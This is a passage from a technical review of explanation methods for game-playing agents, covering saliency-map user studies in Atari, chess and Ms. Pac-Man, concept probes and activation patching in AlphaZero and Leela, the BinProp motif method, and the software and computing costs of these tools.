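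Anderson and colleagues also tested prediction, but their participants predicted each move before seeing its explanation, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier moves. None of the groups improved over the 14 decisions, and the best kind of explanation varied from one decision to another. At three of the decisions, the group with both maps and bars was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, so the amount of information may have been part of the problem.

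Anderson and colleagues' longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals* (2020), reports that people found it especially hard to predict that the agent would ignore enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. In all three situations with a tank, people who had seen reward bars predicted the move better than those who hadn't, including those who had seen only maps. The bars could show that destroying a fort was worth more than destroying a tank. However, people who saw the bars reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only maps.

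### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people find good chess moves. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came with one of three kinds of map or with no map.

| Saliency map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
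| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as "marginally better" than no maps, but in its results, players who saw them solved fewer than half as many puzzles and took about 25 seconds longer than players who saw no maps.

Puri and colleagues also state in their introduction that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and reduces the time by 31% "over existing approaches". Neither figure follows from the table. Compared with Greydanus and colleagues' maps, SARFA raised accuracy by 32 percentage points and reduced the time by 6%. Compared with Iyer and colleagues' maps, the changes were 48 points and 34%. Compared with no map, which is the most important comparison, SARFA raised accuracy by 16 points (28% in relative terms) and reduced the time by 14%. Puri and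 colleagues give no margins of error or significance tests for these differences.

A more basic problem is that the maps may have worked as hints. Stockfish had already found the solving move, and SARFA scored the pieces by their importance to it. In the queen sacrifice on h7, for example, a player who sees the queen, rook and bishop highlighted has much of the solution without learning anything about how Stockfish found it.

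The poor results with the other two methods also fit this explanation. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus and colleagues' maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. Players could have ignored the maps and done about as well as with no map, but they apparently trusted them. By the same reasoning, an accurate map of an engine that had chosen a bad move would probably make players do worse. Gyevnar and Towers accordingly class this experiment as a test of whether an explanation helps a person complete a task, not whether it helps them debug an agent.

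Researchers can check whether people learn from explanations or only use them as hints by showing explanations during practice and then testing people without them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess study of this kind. Participants practised on puzzles with recommended moves and received no explanation, a placebo explanation or a useful one, then attempted a series of test puzzles. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study doesn't evaluate saliency maps, but the same design would work for them. A map highlighting random pieces could serve as the placebo. If players who had practised with SARFA maps then did better on new puzzles without maps, they would have learned something about chess from the maps, though not necessarily about the engine.

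### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 online participants explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to choose the goal from the four options. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

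| Explanation | Correct goals | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the saliency maps didn't help. For all four goals, participants' most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for instance, participants answered 37 times out of 100 that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a goal differ from the ones networks use.

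The task was hard to do with any explanation of a single decision. An agent whose goal is to survive and one whose goal is to eat dots may both turn away from the same ghost for the same reason, and accurate maps of those two decisions could look alike. The written description of the next action helped little more than the map, which supports this interpretation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using single maps to infer long-term goals than against the accuracy of SARFA. It also agrees with Huber and colleagues' finding that well-chosen clips reveal more about an agent's goals than maps do.

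### Satisfaction and confidence

People are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. In Towers and colleagues' study, participants said they understood the saliency maps better than the reward charts, although they identified fewer goals with the maps. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers based on maps, but only 24% of those answers were correct. More confident answers were generally more accurate only for the videos.

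Saliency maps didn't make Huber and colleagues' participants more satisfied either. Average satisfaction with the object task was slightly lower when participants had maps, and none of the four comparisons across the two tasks showed a significant improvement. Fewer than a third of participants' justifications in the object task mentioned the maps, and even fewer did in the agent comparison. Some people found the highlights hard to follow in a moving video.

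*Why the Agent Made that Decision* measured opinion more directly. Participants looked at saliency maps from Super Mario Bros., Enduro and Seaquest and answered yes or no to whether each map seemed reasonable and matched their own understanding. Their answers measure how plausible a map looks. An accurate map should look unreasonable when the agent relies on something irrelevant, so a method that always gets a "yes" may be hiding the agent's mistakes.

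Experience may affect how people interpret the maps. In Huber and colleagues' pilot studies, an agent that hadn't yet learned what mattered had a map that highlighted many areas, and some people thought the agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information. In the main study, participants with AI training chose the better agent more often with maps than without them, but each group had only four or five such people.

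## Explaining chess and Go moves with concepts and words

A saliency map of a chessboard shows which pieces affect an engine's output, but not why they matter or what will happen several moves later. In the position used to introduce SARFA, the map marks White's knight on a4, but the viewer has to work out that the knight protects the bishop on b6. Similarly, piece-level Shapley values give a trapped rook a low number without indicating that it is trapped. Concepts can supply the missing reason, but *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) points out that high-level concepts lack detail about the concrete moves to play.

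### Reading concepts from AlphaZero's network

A concept probe is a simple model that tries to read a human idea from a network's internal activity. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. "The player has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while mobility gives a score. They took many concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. They trained each probe as follows:

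1. Take up to 100,000 positions from human games and compute the concept's value, c, in each.
2. Run AlphaZero's network on these positions and record the activations z of one layer, which are 16,384 numbers.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that minimize the average of (w·z + b − c)², plus a penalty λ(Σ|w_i| + |b|). The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few activations.
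4. Test the probe on new positions.

For yes-or-no concepts, a sigmoid function first squeezes w·z + b into the range from 0 to 1. The score for the other concepts is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − prediction)² / Σ(c − average c)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The network can't add information about a position, because the input already contains all of it. A higher r² in a later layer means the network has put the information into a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes directly on the input as one control, and trained probes to predict random numbers as another.

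They repeated the procedure for every layer and for copies of the network saved over a million training steps. Many concepts started becoming readable around step 32,000, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Stockfish's total score was hardly readable before step 16,000, but by step 64,000 its r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. A second training run gave very similar results.

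A linear probe could detect the opponent's checkmate threats more accurately with each layer, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's replies without any search. Other concepts, such as threats in general, were easiest to detect in an early layer. The network may use them as intermediate results and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, couldn't be detected in any layer.

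McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out such captures because Stockfish's search will find them, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them itself.

### Readable concepts and used concepts

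A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the concept. It may have detected something that merely accompanies the concept, or information that later layers ignore. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and that intervening is difficult because changing the position can change two concepts at once. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Researchers could alter the activations instead, but this might put the network into a state unlike any it reaches in normal play.

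*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) reports Pálsson's work with Yngvi Björnsson measuring the gap between readable and useful concepts. They studied a version of Stockfish that had both a hand-written evaluation function and a small neural network. A weighted sum of the hand-written concepts explained about half of the variation in the network's evaluations. King safety contributed much less to the network's evaluations than to the hand-written function's, and the two sets of evaluations often differed over attacks on the king.

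Pálsson and Björnsson trained one Stockfish network normally and another on data from which they had removed a concept. They then had the two networks play each other and measured the concept's importance by how many Elo rating points weaker the second network was. The table shows how well two probe-based measures correlated with this Elo difference.

| Type of probe | Accuracy on the normal network | Fall in accuracy when training omits the concept |
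|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Pálsson concludes that probe accuracy and importance are only moderately correlated. The correlation of 0.73 is uncertain because it is based on just six concepts, such as bishops of opposite colours or an advantage in queens, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The fall in accuracy seems to be a better guide to importance, but measuring it requires training another network for each concept.

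A low probe score also does not prove that a network lacks the information being probed for. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress and reconstruct chess positions, so they could check what information survived. As training improved the reconstruction of a concept, only the neural-network probe tracked the improvement correctly, while the linear probe missed information that the reconstructions showed was present.

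### Finding future moves inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on the internal activity of Leela's policy network, without its search, to look for moves it might play later. The network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, h4 is the target square of the third move.

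Their main technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on an altered board, with a small change that greatly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
3. Run the puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Record how far the log odds of the correct move, ln[p / (1 − p)], fall.

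In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered them by only 0.55. A removal-based saliency map would often miss the third move's target square, because that square may be empty when the puzzle starts.

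Jenner and colleagues also found a part of one attention layer that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting a single attention weight in that part to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

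This is better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the activations also changed the move probabilities. But the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

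*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's target square mattered in most types of puzzle, while the evidence for the seventh was weak. Cruz also used positions with two about equally good lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it considers both. Cruz adds that these results can't settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

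Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong even though a middle layer has the solution. The third move could still be read with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and interfering with it still lowered the correct move's probability. But 87.3% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the team adjusted the activations to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A learned bias toward safe play had apparently overridden the correct solution.

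These studies all start with something to look for, whereas *Chessformer* (2026) describes a way to extract features first and interpret them afterwards. Many of the features found in a chess network called Maia-3 correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and respond most strongly on the squares involved. Such a feature shows the relevant squares, as a saliency map does, and also suggests why they matter. Showing that the network relies on the feature would still require an intervention.

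### Finding reusable chess ideas with BinProp

Language models can describe a move fluently, but the description may be false. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) therefore splits commentary into claims and checks the factual ones with chess tools. Even a true claim may have little to do with why a move is good. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a language model that chooses its own moves and explains them.

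Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, published in October, address this problem with BinProp, short for "binary properties". A language model proposes a property of a chess position, which they call a motif, and writes it as a Python function that returns true or false. BinProp tests the function on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as clearly worse. The separation is

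Δ = share of winning positions where the motif is true − share of losing positions where it is true

"The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ is above 1 percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate an existing one with an equal or higher Δ. The model gets feedback and tries again, for 100 rounds in all.

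To explain a move, BinProp compares positions that Stockfish reaches after the best move with positions it reaches after a weaker one. It looks for motifs that are true in the first group and false in the second, and ranks them by how well they fit this pattern, multiplied by Δ. A language model then puts the chosen motifs into words, and a program checks statements about piece locations and material against the board.

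### The nearby-negative test

Two groups of positions can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the quality of the move. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the good positions from the bad ones but doesn't explain White's advantage. To catch such motifs, they create a "nearby negative" by following the good line for most of its length, then having the player with the advantage make a weaker move that loses the advantage. The pawn is still on d6 in this position, so the motif is true where it should be false.

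The test uses 100 positions from master games. For each, the language model receives four good and four bad positions. Press and Golubev then test its motifs on eight new good positions, eight new bad ones and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on these three sets, so the d6 motif scores zero if it fails on every nearby negative, even if it classifies every other position correctly.

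They compared BinProp with asking the same eight language models for motifs directly.

| Language model | Asked directly | BinProp | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 26.5 (22.0 to 31.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 14.4 (10.5 to 18.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 4.2 (−0.4 to 8.8) |
| Average of all eight | 7.9% | 23.5% | 15.7 (13.5 to 17.9) |

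Many of the direct answers were superficial. One motif from Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Commentary guided by concept probes on Leela's network did little better, scoring 5.1% with Fable 5.

BinProp's scores are still low. A function that guessed at random, separately for each position, would average about 35%, because it would get roughly half of each group right. Real motifs can do worse because they often give the same answer for a whole group of similar boards, which can reduce one accuracy to zero. The results therefore show a large improvement over direct questions, but they do not show that the motifs reliably separate good positions from bad ones.

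It is also unclear which parts of BinProp help. In shorter runs with about the same amount of computation, three of the four best models did better when they proposed motifs independently, without feedback. In a separate test of the selection step, on motifs from four of the eight models, the ranking formula did no better overall than choosing at random among motifs that fitted the example positions. But checking that fit was essential, since without it one model's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%.

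### What chess masters preferred

Fifteen titled players made 232 comparisons between explanations from BinProp and direct explanations from the same language model. In each comparison, they saw two positions and chose the explanation that better showed why one position was more favorable to White or Black, without knowing which method had produced each explanation.

| Questions included | Choices | Preferred BinProp (95% interval) | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation (95% interval) |
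|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5 to 70.9) | 60.8% (49.8 to 71.5) |
| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 66.9% (49.6 to 82.8) | 68.4% (51.4 to 84.0) |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% (48.4 to 94.7) | 77.5% (52.9 to 95.2) |

All three intervals for BinProp include 50%, so the study doesn't establish that masters prefer it. The evidence that they prefer higher-scoring explanations is slightly stronger, but that interval also includes 50% when all questions are included. Keeping only the questions on which masters agreed tends to enlarge any majority, so the first row is the fairest summary. Two masters who judged the same question chose the same explanation only 63% of the time.

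### Go, and the difference from a saliency map

For Go, Press and Golubev used KataGo to rate the positions. BinProp improved the scores of all eight language models, raising Fable 5 from 15.9% to 31.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 24.5% to 30.0%. When asked directly, the models often described stones at fixed points. BinProp found more general ideas, such as estimating territory from the density of nearby stones, or comparing how many stones each side has in groups that are close to capture. Press and Golubev didn't test the Go explanations on players. BinProp helped in Go, but in draughts Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

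BinProp explains the merits of a move, and Press and Golubev don't claim that it reproduces the engine's reasoning. BinProp uses the engine only to rate positions and continue the game. If two engines gave the same ratings and continuations for different internal reasons, BinProp would explain their moves the same way, but accurate saliency maps of their networks should differ.

A player who wants to learn from a move may only need to know why it is good, but someone looking for a fault in the network needs to know what the network based its choice on. In the puzzles where Leela's network rejects a winning sacrifice, BinProp could help explain why the sacrifice is good, but it couldn't reveal the preference for safe play that led the network to reject it. A saliency map of the network's policy could help explain the rejection itself, but only by showing which pieces or squares affected the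 choice.

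## Available software, what it requires and what it costs to run

Most saliency software for game-playing agents is code that research teams released with their papers. The calculations are short, but they depend on a trained agent, a game simulator and a neural-network library, all of which have changed a great deal since 2017.

For Atari, Greydanus's *visualize atari* (2017) contains the blur-map code and trained agents, including the overfit ones from the hint-pixel experiment. xaitk-saliency has a newer version of the same calculation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* comes with code for its Toybox experiments, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* comes with code for its object-level attention profiles. Nikulin and colleagues published the code for their agents with attention layers. The Python package OCAtari lists the objects on an Atari screen.

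For chess, Puri and colleagues provide SARFA's code and data, and Spinnato computes Shapley values with the chessplainer package. The *lczerolens* package loads Leela Chess Zero's networks into PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, according to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Three general libraries, Captum, SHAP and iNNvestigate, can explain many kinds of network.

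| Tool | Output explained | Access needed | Runs per explanation | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur maps | All logits together, or V(s) | Scores, plus the LSTM's memory | 257 for both maps | Atari |
| SARFA | The chosen move compared with the others | A score for every legal move | One per piece or patch, plus one | Chess, Go, Atari |
| Toybox experiments | Same as the map under test | A simulator that can be altered, plus whatever the map needs | The map's own cost for every altered state | Breakout, Amidar |
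| chessplainer | White's winning chance | Scores only | Up to 10,000 | Chess |
| Attention profiles | The agent's output, through its last hidden layer | Gradients and object labels | 50 forward passes, up to 25,650 backward | Four Atari games, custom Pong |
| Attention-layer agents | No particular output | Retraining | None extra | Atari |
| lczerolens with another library | Outputs of a Leela network, such as its policy | Gradients, for most uses | One backward pass for a gradient map | Chess |
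| Captum, SHAP, iNNvestigate | Whatever the user selects | Gradients or scores, depending on the method | From one to thousands | Any, after adaptation |
| OCAtari | None (it finds objects) | The console's memory or the screen | None | Atari |

SARFA needs only scores, but it needs one for every legal move, which makes it awkward to use with a chess engine. An engine normally reports a score only for its best line, so the user has to set the engine to report scores for all the moves at once or search each move separately.

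### Running old code on current software

Greydanus's code needs Python 3.6 and PyTorch 0.2. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 on 2 September and planned a new release every two months in 2026. The blur-map notebook by Greydanus and colleagues uses the game interface OpenAI Gym, which has had no updates since October 2022, according to *Gymnasium* (2024). Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, had more than 18 million downloads by May 2025.

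Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* describe version 1.3.0, released on 22 April 2026, and several earlier changes that affect old saliency code. Version 1.2 dropped support for Python 3.8 and 3.9, so it and later versions don't support the blur code's Python 3.6. Since version 1.0, programs must import a separate package, ale_py, before creating an Atari game. Gymnasium reports the end of a game and a forced stop as separate signals, so loops written for the original Gym need editing. The Shimmy package converts simulators with the old interface, which may help with Toybox, but it doesn't update the code that runs the agent.

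To use the blur method now, users can keep the old versions of all the software in an isolated installation, which lets them load the original agents and repeat the original experiments. They can also copy the scoring formula into a current program and apply it to a new agent. The formula takes only a few lines, so this is usually easier unless the aim is to reproduce the 2017 results.

The xaitk-saliency example goes part of the way. It accepts PyTorch 1.9 or later and loads the original Breakout agent's weights, but it still requires Gym 0.26.2 and a version of NumPy, the standard numerical library, below 2.0. It also contains two mistakes that anyone reusing it should correct:

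- It computes maps for frames 638 to 1,238, but lays the map for frame 688 over its still picture of frame 1,070. The accompanying video pairs maps and frames correctly.
- It runs each frame with the LSTM memory from one step too early, so that memory lacks the frame just before. The effect is probably small, because the altered and unaltered frames use the same memory.

Of the Atari research projects, Beylier and colleagues' attention profiles should need the least adaptation. They used Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, a collection of training algorithms written for PyTorch. Atrey and colleagues' Toybox agents came from the older OpenAI Baselines. Nikulin and colleagues last changed their code in December 2020.

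Chess tools depend less on a particular simulator, since engines share a standard text interface. Spinnato used Stockfish 17.1 and Leela 0.31.2, and a newer engine should work in their place. But its scores may differ, so a published saliency map should include the engine's version and search limit. The SARFA project page doesn't list a Python or engine version for its code.

lczerolens had ten releases after its start in early 2024, and Ecosyste.ms counted 161 code uploads in the last year it recorded. Nearly all the work came from one person, Yoann Poupart, who made 62 of the 65 proposed changes and opened all 33 issues. The package installs with one command and can fetch a ready-made network. However, the introductory example of how to explain that network was still an unfinished placeholder, and the online demonstration was under construction. It is a convenient way to get a Leela network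 into PyTorch, but users should expect to write the explanation step themselves.

### General libraries and object labels

Captum works with PyTorch networks and includes gradient, integrated-gradient, Grad-CAM and perturbation methods. SHAP can in some cases work from scores alone; chessplainer uses SHAP's sampling version. iNNvestigate provides gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation for Keras networks, so an agent trained in PyTorch would need converting first. Beylier and colleagues avoided the conversion by using Zennit, which offers relevance propagation, gradients and SmoothGrad in PyTorch.

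With any of these libraries, the user has to write a function that takes a frame and returns the one number to explain. The user can therefore choose the difference between two Q-values or two logits, which removes shifts common to all actions. The original blur code would need changes to do this. For a recurrent agent, the function must also hold the memory fixed while the library alters the frame.

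None of the general libraries can identify which pixels are a ball or a ghost. Beylier and colleagues read object positions from the Atari console's memory, using an earlier project's list of what each address stores. They labelled fixed objects by their place on the screen. Objects in their own version of Pong were easier to label because each had a known colour. OCAtari automates this kind of labelling and can also search the picture for objects. For games where neither approach works, Beylier and colleagues suggest automatic image segmentation, though they haven't tested it.

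Besides labels, an attention profile requires frames with every object in view, and a Space Invaders agent that never shoots produces no frames showing its own shots. Beylier and colleagues therefore collected frames from ten untrained and ten trained agents. In Breakout, generating new frames for each measurement gave similar results to reusing these.

HackAtari is a better choice than Toybox for most new experiments that change the game itself, unless they need Toybox's finer control over the state. HackAtari covers 33 games, compared with Toybox's three. Gymnasium's options for adding noise to the rendered image aren't enough for these experiments.

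### From one backward pass to thousands of engine calls

A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass for each output. Assuming a pass takes a millisecond, the map takes a few milliseconds. SmoothGrad, with the 20 noisy copies that Beylier and colleagues used, takes about 20 times as long.

A blur map of the same frame takes 257 forward passes, or about a quarter of a second. The 601-frame clip in the xaitk-saliency example takes 154,457 passes, or about two and a half minutes. Greydanus and colleagues' notebook runs roughly twice as many passes as necessary because it scores the actor and the critic in separate calls. The xaitk-saliency code scores them together but sends the altered frames to the network one at a time. Sending them as a batch would be much faster on a graphics processor.

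Computing time rises quickly when a study needs maps for many games. Making blur maps for 1,000 steps in each of 50 games, about the scale of one condition in the Amidar score experiment, takes 12.85 million passes. At a millisecond each, the passes take more than three and a half hours.

Computing an attention profile takes one backward pass per frame to find the important units in the last hidden layer, then another for each unit kept. The layer has 512 units, so 50 frames could take up to 50 × 513 = 25,650 backward passes. Beylier and colleagues drop the least relevant units partly to save time. They report that the overall pattern was consistent even with few frames, so a first look can use fewer than 50. Training the agents takes much more computing. Their runs used an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, along with up to 18 processor cores and 125 GB of memory.

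Chess engines that search are slower than any of these networks. In a position with 14 pieces besides the kings and 30 legal moves, SARFA has to examine 15 boards, the original and one for each removed piece. Scoring every move separately on each board takes up to 450 searches, or 45 seconds if the engine is allowed 0.1 seconds per score. At the same speed, a Shapley map with chessplainer's maximum of 10,000 boards takes 1,000 seconds, even though it needs only one score per board.

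### Why chessplainer's stated run time doesn't fit its settings

Spinnato reports about 5 minutes for 14 pieces on a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro chip. But searching 10,000 boards for 0.1 seconds each would take nearly 17 minutes, plus 5 seconds for the original position.

Part of the gap could come from repeated boards, which random orders often produce when nearly all or nearly none of the pieces are present. With 14 pieces, 10,000 sampled boards would include only about 5,000 different ones. If the program stored its results, the time would fall to a little over eight minutes. Illegal boards that the program scores as draws take no search time either. Parallel searches, or fewer boards than the maximum, could account for the rest. Spinnato doesn't explain the difference, so anyone planning to analyse many positions should allow for the longer time.

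Positions with few pieces don't need sampling. Thirteen pieces give 8,192 possible boards, fewer than the maximum for sampling, and evaluating each once gives Shapley values with no sampling error. Ten pieces give 1,024 boards, which take less than two minutes to evaluate. Spinnato also suggests removing pieces in groups, which reduces the number of boards but makes the explanation coarser.

The time limits affect the pieces' values as well as the running time. The values must add up to the 5-second evaluation of the real position, so any difference between that and a 0.1-second evaluation of the same board becomes part of those values. A faster computer also searches further in 0.1 seconds, so the same settings can produce different maps on different machines. Limiting each search to a fixed number of nodes would make results easier to reproduce.

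### What the tools don't cover

No shared benchmark spans Atari and board games. The *Chess Saliency Dataset* covers only chess, Huber and colleagues' comparison only Atari, and Wäldchen and colleagues' tournament only Connect Four. Each also measures something different, so a method's rank on one is weak evidence of how it would do on the others. For Atari, *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* released agents trained with several algorithms, along with code to load and visualize them. Researchers can use it to compare methods on the same agents, but it doesn't provide correct saliency maps for them.

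Finding suitable software is also difficult. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents and found no agreed way to classify the methods. The survey includes papers only up to 2024, so it leaves out chessplainer and the attention profiles. Saulières also notes a shortage of methods that find which part of a state would have to change for the agent to act differently.

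The chess tools don't separate the contribution of an engine's search from that of its network. SARFA and chessplainer use the final scores, which combine the two, while lczerolens gives access to the network without the search. A partial workaround is to make two SARFA maps with Leela, one from the network's own move scores and one from the scores after a long search. Pieces that appear only on the second map matter because of something the search found. The comparison would not show which line of play made them matter. To show that, a tool would have to record how removing each piece changes the search tree.
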